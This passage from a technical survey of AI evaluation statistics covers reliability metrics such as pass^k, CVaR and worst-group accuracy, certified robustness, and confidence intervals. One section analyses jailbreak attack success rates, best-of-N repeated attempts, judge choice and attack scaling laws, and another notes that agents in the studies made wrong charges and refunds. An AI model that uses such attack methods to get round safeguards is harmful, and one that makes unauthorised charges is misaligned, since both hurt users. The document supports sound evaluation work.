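Clamping the ratio at 1 can bias the average score downward when tests are small. Suppose a perturbation has no effect on an agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs, and each accuracy comes from 130 independent runs. Chance will typically move the ratio about 0.10 above or below 1. Clamping removes the upward errors and keeps the downward ones, so the average score is about 0.96, as if the perturbation did slight damage. Clamping also hides any real improvement. Publishing the two accuracies next to the ratio solves both problems and shows whether a ratio of 0.95 belongs to an agent that solves 90% of tasks or 30%.

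The three ratios belong to a set of twelve metrics, which the researchers group under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Calibration, the agreement between average confidence and the actual success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks that the agent gets right, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models do worse. For safety, a language model looked for broken rules in the agents' records, and the score is

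$$1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because averaging could hide an agent's rare but catastrophic actions. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. The score combines dissimilar things, and the researchers advise users to look at the individual metrics relevant to their application.

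Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability makes the extra reliability metrics redundant only when accuracy is perfect. Below that, it still matters whether an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks, which its owner can identify and exclude, or on different tasks each time. The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one software framework for each. With 26 τ-bench tasks, the result on a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points.

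### Running the same task several times

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with random sampling switched off where possible. Results still varied, since small differences in how servers do arithmetic can change a model's output. They scored the consistency of each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Consistency was low across all models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

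A more direct measure for someone who depends on an agent is *pass^k*, which came into use with τ-bench in 2024. It is the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an evaluator runs each of *T* tasks *n* times and task *t* succeeds *c* times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\binom{c_t}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A task's contribution to pass^*k* is the share of its possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.6 to pass^2.

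Two agents can both succeed in 80% of runs and have very different pass^5 scores. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks has a pass^5 of 0.80, while one with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The similarly named *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second agent's pass@5 is nearly perfect, at 0.9997. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works. It is badly misleading for an agent that issues refunds, because every attempt takes effect.

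Like other repeated-trial figures, pass^k has to be published with its number of trials, *k*. Running 26 tasks five times each gives a better estimate of how the agent does on those tasks, but the sample is still 26 tasks.

When answers get graded scores, evaluators can use the *worst-at-k* score. OpenAI used it in HealthBench, its 2025 test of health conversations, which scores each answer against criteria written by physicians. Worst-at-k is the expected score of the worst of *k* answers to the same conversation, averaged over conversations. With *n* recorded answers to a conversation, sorted from the worst score *s*₍₁₎ to the best, the estimate for that conversation is

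$$\text{worst-at-}k=\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1}\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_{(i)}$$

If four answers score 20, 70, 75 and 80, the average is 61, the worst-at-2 score is 46 and the worst-at-4 score is 20. A large fall from the average shows that the quality of advice depends heavily on luck. The measure is a poor guide to which conversations are hard, and a model that gives the same poor answer every time shows no fall. Judging errors also matter more than usual, since a single answer graded too harshly can become the minimum.

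### The worst group

An evaluator with several known conditions or groups of users can report the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \text{Acc}_g$$

The worst-group score suits a buyer who wants a minimum standard for every group, because a high score on a large group cannot make up for a low score on a small one. However, it ignores the scores of all the other groups. Suppose a driving system scores 96% in clear weather, 90% in rain, 71% in fog and 70% in snow. If an update raises the fog score to 89%, it removes most of the fog failures, but the worst-group score stays at 70%.

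The figure also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Splitting snow into light and heavy snow will usually lower it, and merging fog with rain may hide a problem with one of them. The figure leaves out groups that nobody has identified. With few cases per group, the lowest observed accuracy tends to be lower than the true minimum, because picking the lowest of several estimates favors those that chance has pushed down.

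### The worst fraction of cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which comes from finance, needs no groups. It is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of cases. For a loss *L*, a fraction α and a cut-off *q* that marks off the worst α of cases, the definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=q+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\bigl[\max(L-q,\,0)\bigr]$$

For scores, where low values are bad, evaluators average the lowest values instead. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give an example in which a system scores 0 in 4% of runs, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in the rest. The worst 10% consists of all the 0s and three quarters of the 0.5s, so its average is 0.3. Some writers use CVaR₉₅ for the average of the worst 5%.

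CVaR is useful only when losses differ in size. If every case is either a success (0) or a failure (1), CVaR adds no information beyond the failure rate *p*. When *p* is below α, CVaR is just *p*/α, so a 2% failure rate gives a CVaR of 0.4 at the 5% level. When *p* is above α, the worst fraction α of cases contains only failures and CVaR is 1. At the same 5% level, a system that fails on 6% of cases therefore gets the same CVaR as one that fails on 60%.

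Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to rank 11 language models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three other language-model judges (some of them also among the models under test) rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The method converts each rating *h* between 0 and 1 into −log(1 − *h*) and adds up the four results, so that severe or combined problems weigh heavily. The ranking uses the average of this sum over the worst 5% of prompts for each model, or about 45 prompts:

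| Model | Mean risk | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

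Ranking the models in the table by mean gives the same order as ranking them by CVaR, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet trade places. No two models whose means are within 10% of each other differ by more than about 13% in CVaR. The table therefore does not support Abhishek and colleagues' argument that averages hide large differences in worst-case behaviour, or the mention in their abstract of models with similar average risk and more than twofold differences in the tail. For these models, a buyer who used the mean would have made nearly the same choice as one who used CVaR.

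The choice of scale matters about as much as the choice between mean and tail. Without the logarithm, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places in the ranking. Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as ordinal, so a higher score is worse but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. Averaging over a tail relies on those distances. A refusal can also get a low risk score without helping the user. When the team resampled the prompts, they could distinguish 80% of model pairs, and the uncertain pairs were mostly neighbours in the ranking. They therefore recommend sorting models into tiers and excluding those above a chosen limit, which seems sensible.

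CVaR is also expensive to estimate. The worst 5% of 200 prompts is ten prompts, and the other 190 serve only to locate the cut-off. In large samples its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{tail}}^2+(1-\alpha)(\text{CVaR}_\alpha-q)^2}{\alpha n}$$

where σ²_tail is the variance of the losses beyond the cut-off. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most are small and a few are large. A test with 200 prompts estimates the mean with a standard error of 0.07. The CVaR at 5% is about 4.0, and the same test estimates it with a standard error of 0.44. Reducing that to 0.07 would take about 7,800 prompts.

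### Spending a fixed budget on the tail

When a system works in steps, an evaluator can sometimes do better by testing individual steps than by running more tests from start to finish. For example, a workflow might have a language model answer a question and then review its answer several times. Few runs reach the points where the worst outcomes begin, such as the step after a tool has returned a wrong value. If the evaluator can start the workflow from any point, they can query that step directly, as often as they like.

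Tail-Influence Sampling, the method of Bourigault and colleagues, decides how many queries each step should get. It begins with a small pilot that queries all steps equally. From the pilot data it builds a rough model of the whole workflow and calculates how much each observed outcome of a step would shift the estimated CVaR. The standard deviation of these shifts is the step's *tail influence*, σ. A step has little influence if its outcomes are predictable or if they make no difference to the worst runs, even when every run passes through it. If step *g* gets *n_g* queries, the expected squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

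$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

For a fixed total, this sum is smallest when the number of queries for each step is proportional to its σ, a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys. With 100 queries and two steps whose influences are 1 and 3, an even split gives an error of 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20, while a split of 25 and 75 gives 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16. The reduction in error is larger when influence is concentrated in fewer steps. If only one of ten steps affects the tail, the ideal allocation has a tenth of the error of an even split. The method still reserves a small share of queries for all steps, and it uses only new queries for the final estimate.

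On CliffWalking, a simulated walk along a cliff edge, the method's squared error was 41% lower than that of allocating queries by how often runs visit each step, and 76% lower than that of complete runs using the same total resources.

The first results on language models were worse. In workflows of six calls on multiple-choice exam questions, the plain method had a larger error than an even split for two of the six models. A small pilot can miss a rare, terrible outcome, and the method then gives too small a share to the step that produces it. To prevent this, Bourigault and colleagues averaged the influence-based shares with shares based on visits. This version's error was 6% to 9% of the error of an even split, and it was the lowest of all the methods compared for five of the six models.

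Allocating test runs to measure the tail helps only when the tail contains information that the mean does not. If fewer than α of the runs fall short of the best possible score, CVaR is a rescaled mean, as in the case of simple successes and failures. On reviews of financial calculations, where serious errors were rare, an allocation aimed at the mean was more accurate than one aimed at the tail in 15 of 16 settings. The language-model tests also replayed stored outputs, so they do not measure how much money or time the method would save on a live system. Many deployed agents cannot restart from an arbitrary point, so the method cannot be used on them.

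### Loss and recovery over time

For a system that runs continuously, the length of a failure can matter as much as its depth. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, compare how an AI agent performs over time with and without disturbances. One of their measures is the area between the two curves:

$$\text{loss}=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\bigl(R_{\text{undisturbed}}(t)-R_{\text{disturbed}}(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

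*R* is the agent's reward, a score for how well it is doing its job. The other measures are the lowest reward, the time taken to reach it (degradation time), the highest reward after that point, and the time taken to reach that (restoration time). These are needed because the area alone cannot distinguish a total outage of ten minutes from a 10% loss that lasts 100 minutes, and the difference would matter greatly to a hospital.

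They tried these measures on an agent that manages power flows in a simulated grid in five-minute steps. In one episode, performance fell for about 190 steps (16 hours of grid time) and recovered over about 110 (9 hours). They disturbed the agent's sensor readings with random faults, small calculated errors, and an attacker trained to do as much damage as possible. The trained attacker had by far the largest effect, cutting both the total reward and the time before a blackout to less than 30% of normal.

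The recovery measures do not reflect this. The area per 1,000 steps was 109 under the trained attacker but 146 when a random fault appeared with 40% probability per step, and performance dipped less often under the attacker than under any other disturbance. This is probably because a blackout ends the episode, leaving no long recovery to measure. Averages over the time a system survives therefore leave out the worst outcome. The results for random faults were also erratic, with areas of 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78 at probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. This variation is most likely due to chance, since each average covers only 35 episodes.

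Another difficulty is that restoration time is measured until performance peaks, so a system that returns to 95% of normal within minutes but improves slightly for the rest of the day gets a long restoration time. Operators would learn more from the time the system takes to return to a level they have declared acceptable.

### Matching the metric to the decision

It is best to choose the metric before seeing any results. In the credit experiment, the same attack did either 97% more damage under stress or 6% less, depending on the metric, so a researcher who chose afterwards could have reported whichever result looked more interesting. The choice should depend on how someone will use the number. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same agent may be unacceptable if it works alone and its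 failures are unpredictable. Someone who plans to let the agent work alone therefore needs a repeated-trial measure, which a person who checks its work can do without.

| Decision | Metric | Figures to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which system to use in the condition | Accuracy within the condition | Ordinary accuracy and prevalence |
| Whether a fault causes failures, or a fix prevents them | Drop on matched inputs | Both accuracies |
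| Whether to test in harsher conditions | Ratio at several levels of severity | The accuracy at each level |
| Whether every known group gets acceptable service | Worst-group accuracy | Number of cases in each group |
| Whether to reject a system because its worst errors cost too much | CVaR of a graded loss | Number of cases in the tail |
| Whether an agent can repeat a task unsupervised | pass^k | *k* and the number of tasks |
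| Whether the quality of advice depends on luck | Worst-at-k | *k* and the average score |
| How much backup a continuous service needs | Depth of the loss and time to an acceptable level | Number of runs that never recovered |

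## Measuring performance under deliberate attack

A system's failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill, budget, goals and knowledge of the system, and on who decides what counts as a success, whereas its failure rate in fog should be about the same whoever runs the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the harm rates in published safety evaluations are therefore not properties of the model alone. Changing the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker or the sampling will give a different rate for the same model.

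### What an attack success rate has to state

Testers usually start from a list of *goals*, which are forbidden requests that the attacker wants the model to fulfil. They attack the model on each goal, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides which outputs count as successes. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is normally the share of goals achieved, although the name sounds like the share of attempts that worked. If an attacker makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds once on each, the ASR is 100% by goals but 2% by attempts.

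Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons of these rates often fail to support the conclusions drawn from them. Two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if each is a valid measurement of its quantity. A reader can check this only if the publication states several things:

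| What to state | How it affects the rate |
|---|---|
| The goals and where they came from | Easy or harmless requests raise it |
| The rule for success and the judge | A lenient judge counts vague or useless answers |
| What the attacker knows and has access to | An attacker who can inspect the model has more to work with |
| The number of attempts per goal, and how the testers combined them | More attempts raise it if one success is enough |
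| Whether a single attack had to work on every goal | Allowing a different attack for each goal raises it |
| Whether the testers tuned the attack on the same goals or model | Tuning on the test goals usually raises it |
| The model's version and settings | Settings that make outputs more random can raise it over many attempts |

Even the technical names are ambiguous. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks works, and others use it for the success rate of the best single attack. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the goals, the Top-1 rate is 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

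Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of goals against the chat model Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established attack. The new attack collected 392 responses for each goal and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established attack got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. The comparison therefore cannot show which attack is better.

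Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses to each goal at each of the model's 49 sampling settings. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of goals with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the outputs became more random. More randomness reduced the chance of success on many goals and raised it on others from practically zero to slightly more. With 49 attempts, even a 5% chance per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success.

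They also sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times, with no attack technique, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 techniques by Chu and colleagues, the best reached 88% on this model with about as many attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a new technique works within *k* attempts should show that it succeeds more often than sending the plain request *k* times.

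The same 160 requests show how the choice of goals can make a success rate misleading. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any usage policy forbids. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. High rates in this category are therefore weak evidence that the models are unsafe. Rates for different categories can be compared only if the requests are matched for difficulty, or if the requests in each category come from real use and the question is how often the model complies there.

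Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. With a rule-based judge, one attack's measured success rate was 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. A comparison is biased if the judge makes more errors on one system's outputs than on another's.

### Success per attempt and success within *k* attempts

If each attempt at a goal has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

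$$1-(1-p)^k$$

This is pass@k from the attacker's point of view. For more than one attempt, putting the average *p* for a whole test into the formula gives the right answer only if every goal is equally hard.

Two hypothetical sets of 100 goals both have an average *p* of 10%. In the uniform set, every goal has a *p* of 10%. In the mixed set, ten easy goals have a *p* of 91% and 90 hard ones have 1%.

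| Attempts per goal | Goals achieved, uniform set | Goals achieved, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% |

In the mixed set, the attacker achieves the easy goals almost at once and is left with goals that have a 1% chance of success per attempt. The formula with the average *p* predicts 65% at ten attempts for both sets. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, this formula overestimates success within two or more attempts, because the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over the goals is larger than the same expression at the average *p*.

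To estimate success within *k* attempts, a tester can make *n* attempts at each of *G* goals, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the successes *c* on each goal:

$$\text{ASR}(k)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left[1-\binom{n-c_g}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For each goal, the bracket is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain at least one success. A goal with one success in ten attempts contributes 0.5 to the rate for five attempts. The estimate assumes that attempts do not affect one another. An attacker may do better than the estimate by learning from each refusal, and will do worse if the provider blocks their account after three suspicious requests.

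The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attack that did worse with one attempt per goal did better with 15.

### Why the last goals take so many attempts

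For a single goal, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially. With a *p* of 10%, it halves about every seven attempts. Averaged over many goals, success often approaches 100% much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that the average success rate of repeated attacks on several leading models approximately followed a *power law*:

$$-\log \text{ASR}(k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

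When ASR is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of goals not yet achieved. If *b* is 0.3, each halving of that share takes about ten times as many attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the pattern by unequal difficulty. Using the data of Hughes and colleagues on 159 HarmBench requests, they confirmed that the shortfall for each individual request does fall exponentially. After *k* attempts, the goals that remain are mostly those with a *p* below about 1/*k*, so the average depends on how many such goals there are. If the density of goals near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), with constant *C*, the share still unachieved is approximately

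$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp\;\approx\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, a fixed number for a given *b*. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law requires this kind of density near zero. The mixed set in the table does not have it. Once only its hard goals remained, the decline would be exponential again.

Llama 3 8B is an exception that fits the explanation well. Success against it rose faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on every request within their budget, so the test contained no nearly impossible goals to slow the average down. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result from theory, using a model borrowed from the physics of interacting spins. In that model, the shortfall also declines as a power of the number of attempts.

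Feng and colleagues use unequal difficulty to predict success at budgets too large to test. They assume that the values of *p* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the successes and failures in *n* attempts per goal. The fit gives the exponent *b*, and the prediction for a larger number of attempts *N* is

$$\text{ASR}(N)\approx 1-\bigl(1-\text{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{b}$$

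For example, if an attacker achieves 60% of goals within 100 attempts and *b* is 0.4, the predicted rate within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.40 × 0.398, or 84%. Feng and colleagues predicted success within 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

The test can barely check the prediction's assumption about the hardest goals. A goal on which 100 attempts have failed may have a *p* of one in 1,000, or it may be impossible. Under a beta distribution, every goal has a *p* above zero, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a fifth of the goals were impossible, the true rate could never exceed 80%. The fitted exponent also applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of goals that produced it.

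### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers can measure how much effort it takes to find a new failure, instead of counting successes for a fixed effort. Ziegler and colleagues did this for four versions of the classifier in their story filter, whose results on ordinary text were indistinguishable. Without the word-substitution tool, contractors needed 20 minutes per failure against the original classifier (95% interval 16 to 24) and 44 minutes against the final one (31 to 67), an increase by a factor of 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5). With the tool, the intervals were 12 to 14 minutes for the original and 24 to 29 for the final version.

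The precision of such an average depends on how many failures the testers find. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, an average based on *m* failures has a typical error of about 1/√*m* of its value, which is 20% for 25 failures. Under the same assumption, the average times imply that a contractor with the tool would find a failure within an hour about 99% of the time against the original classifier and 90% of the time against the final one. Given an afternoon, an attacker would almost certainly find a failure in either classifier.

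The time also depends on the testers. Contractors tended to find borderline cases, especially against the final classifier, while the researchers found more blatant failures with the same tool, partly because they searched differently. A fair comparison therefore needs the same kind of testers for every system. Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day and had other contractors confirm every failure. One researcher also rated the severity of ten failures per classifier without knowing which classifier each came from. The failures of the more thoroughly trained classifiers seemed somewhat less severe, which the times alone would not have shown.

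For automated attacks, the number of attempts measures effort. In the earlier example, an attacker would need seven attempts per goal to achieve half the goals in the uniform set and 59 to achieve half of those in the mixed set. Attempts are easier to count and reproduce than people's working hours, but the count is specific to the attack used, and an inventive person may find a quicker way.

### Certifying that no small change works

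Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often done far worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Certification* proves that no change to an input up to a stated size can alter the system's output, so testers don't have to guess what the next attacker will try. For a given set of inputs and a given size and type of change, the true worst-case accuracy is, apart from chance errors, at least the certified accuracy (the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly with such a proof) and at most the accuracy under the attacks that testers have tried.

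Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify large image classifiers. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the class that comes up most often. An attacker's small change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, which can change only some of the votes. If the winning class has a probability of at least *p* among noisy copies, a change of size *d* can reduce that probability to no less than

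$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *d* is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The class still wins as long as this probability is above one half, so the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to put a lower confidence bound on its probability. They calculated the radius from that bound, and the method abstained if the bound was below one half. For each image, the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%.

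This means that the number of samples limits the radius. In the best possible case, all *n* noisy copies get the same class. If the true probability were below 0.001^(1/*n*), a result this good would occur less than 0.1% of the time. The lower bound is therefore 0.001^(1/*n*), and the largest radius anyone can certify is σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/*n*)):

| Noisy copies, all given the same class | Lower bound on *p* | Largest certifiable radius |
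|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

These limits apply even to a classifier that no change could fool. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, so Cohen and colleagues' figure of roughly 100,000 is right only to an order of magnitude. Their summary table lists a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but 100,000 copies allow at most 1.91 at that noise level, so the entry is probably a misprint for σ = 1.

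Adding more noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier with σ = 0.25 got 67% of images right and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it got 44% right and had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255. These percentages come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Taking a larger number of noisy copies of each image does not reduce that margin.

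The sampling is slow. It took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and would take 28 hours per image with a model that needs a second for each answer. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows how to use fewer samples when the tester only needs to know whether an input is robust at one chosen radius. The method uses *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

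Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, applied smoothing to models that answer questions about images, with a judge sorting the answers into harmful and harmless. They report that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with minimal loss. This is plausible when the votes on an image are somewhat divided. If 99% of noisy copies agree, the certified radius is about 2.29σ with 100,000 copies and 1.98σ with 1,000. But when all copies agree, using 1,000 instead of 100,000 reduces the radius by about a third, from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. The certificate holds only if the judge's error rate is bounded, and it covers changes to the image but not to the accompanying text. It also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, so a company that deploys the original model without the vote gets no guarantee.

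Text is harder to certify because it consists of separate symbols. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that adding a little normally distributed noise makes sense for a pixel but not for a word. SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, instead changes characters at random and combines the model's responses to the altered prompts. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once some fixed number of characters has changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. The paper proposes the weaker assumption that the attack still succeeds with at most some small probability. Testers have to estimate that probability from known attacks, so the guarantee may not hold for a new one.

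## Computing intervals and sample sizes from few adverse cases

Suppose that an evaluator has recordings of 20 foggy drives, each from a different day, and that a driving system fails on 2 of them. The obvious estimate of its conditional failure rate is 10%. But a system with a true rate of 5% would fail on two or more of the 20 drives about a quarter of the time, and a system with a true rate of 20% would fail on two or fewer about a fifth of the time. A confidence interval turns this uncertainty into a range. The methods below apply to a single adverse condition, with independent cases and at least one failure. (A test that saw no failures needs separate treatment, and related cases need a correction.)

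### Four intervals for 2 failures in 20

Most textbooks start with the *Wald interval*. For *k* failures in *n* cases, with an observed rate of *p̂* = *k*/*n*, it is

$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 failures in 20, it runs from −3.1% to 23.1%. The negative end is impossible but fairly harmless, since anyone can read it as zero. The upper end is the real problem. It excludes a true rate of 25%, yet a system with that rate would show two or fewer failures in about 9% of such tests, which is hardly rare enough to rule it out.

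The Wald interval goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Suppose the true rate is 25% but a test of 20 cases shows 10%. The true standard error is 9.7 points, but the formula gives 6.7. A test that happens to produce few failures therefore gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. The formula also assumes that chance errors are symmetrical, which they cannot be when the true rate is close to zero.

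The *Wilson interval* gives each candidate rate its own standard error. It contains every rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within *z* standard errors of *p*. Solving that condition for *p* gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

or 2.8% to 30.1% for the foggy drives.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end, 31.7%, is the failure rate at which the probability of two or fewer failures in 20 cases is 2.5%. Its lower end, 1.2%, is the rate at which the probability of two or more failures is 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever that rate is. Coverage is usually above 95%, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

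A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which failure rates seemed plausible before the test. If all rates between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible, the distribution after *k* failures in *n* cases is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. For 2 failures in 20 cases, its middle 95% runs from 3.0% to 30.4%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. People often read confidence intervals this way too, but a 95% confidence level means only that 95% of the intervals from repeated tests would contain the true rate. With the uniform prior, the mean of the beta distribution equals the failure rate after adding one failure and one success to the data. For 2 failures in 2,000 cases, that raises the estimate from 0.10% to 0.15%, so the choice of prior needs some thought when failures are rare.

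| Interval | Range for 2 failures in 20 | How often it covers a true rate of 10% when *n* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −3.1% to 23.1% | 87.6% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% | 95.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.2% to 31.7% | 98.9% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 3.0% to 30.4% | 95.7% |

The last column gives the total binomial probability of the counts whose interval contains 10%. The Wald interval does badly mainly because 12% of such tests have no failures, which produces an interval of zero width.

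### How the intervals perform in practice

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that language model evaluations should not rely on the theorem when they have fewer than a few hundred cases. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests at each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the test results, also contained the true accuracy too rarely in small tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their target at every test size.

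The simulation favours the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues concentrated the true accuracies around high, middling or low values, the Bayesian intervals came out too wide. This error is safer than making the intervals too narrow, and it shrank fairly quickly as the tests got larger.

For adverse inputs, the 92.5% coverage figure for the Wald interval is probably optimistic, since most of the simulated accuracies were well away from 0 and 1. With 100 cases and a true failure rate of 2%, the interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. Thousands of cases do not necessarily fix the problem. For 2 failures in 5,000 cases, the Wald interval extends below zero, from −0.015% to 0.095%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.011% to 0.146%. "A few hundred cases" is a reasonable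 rule for accuracies near the middle of the scale, but for rare failures it makes more sense to judge the sample by its number of failures than by its number of cases.

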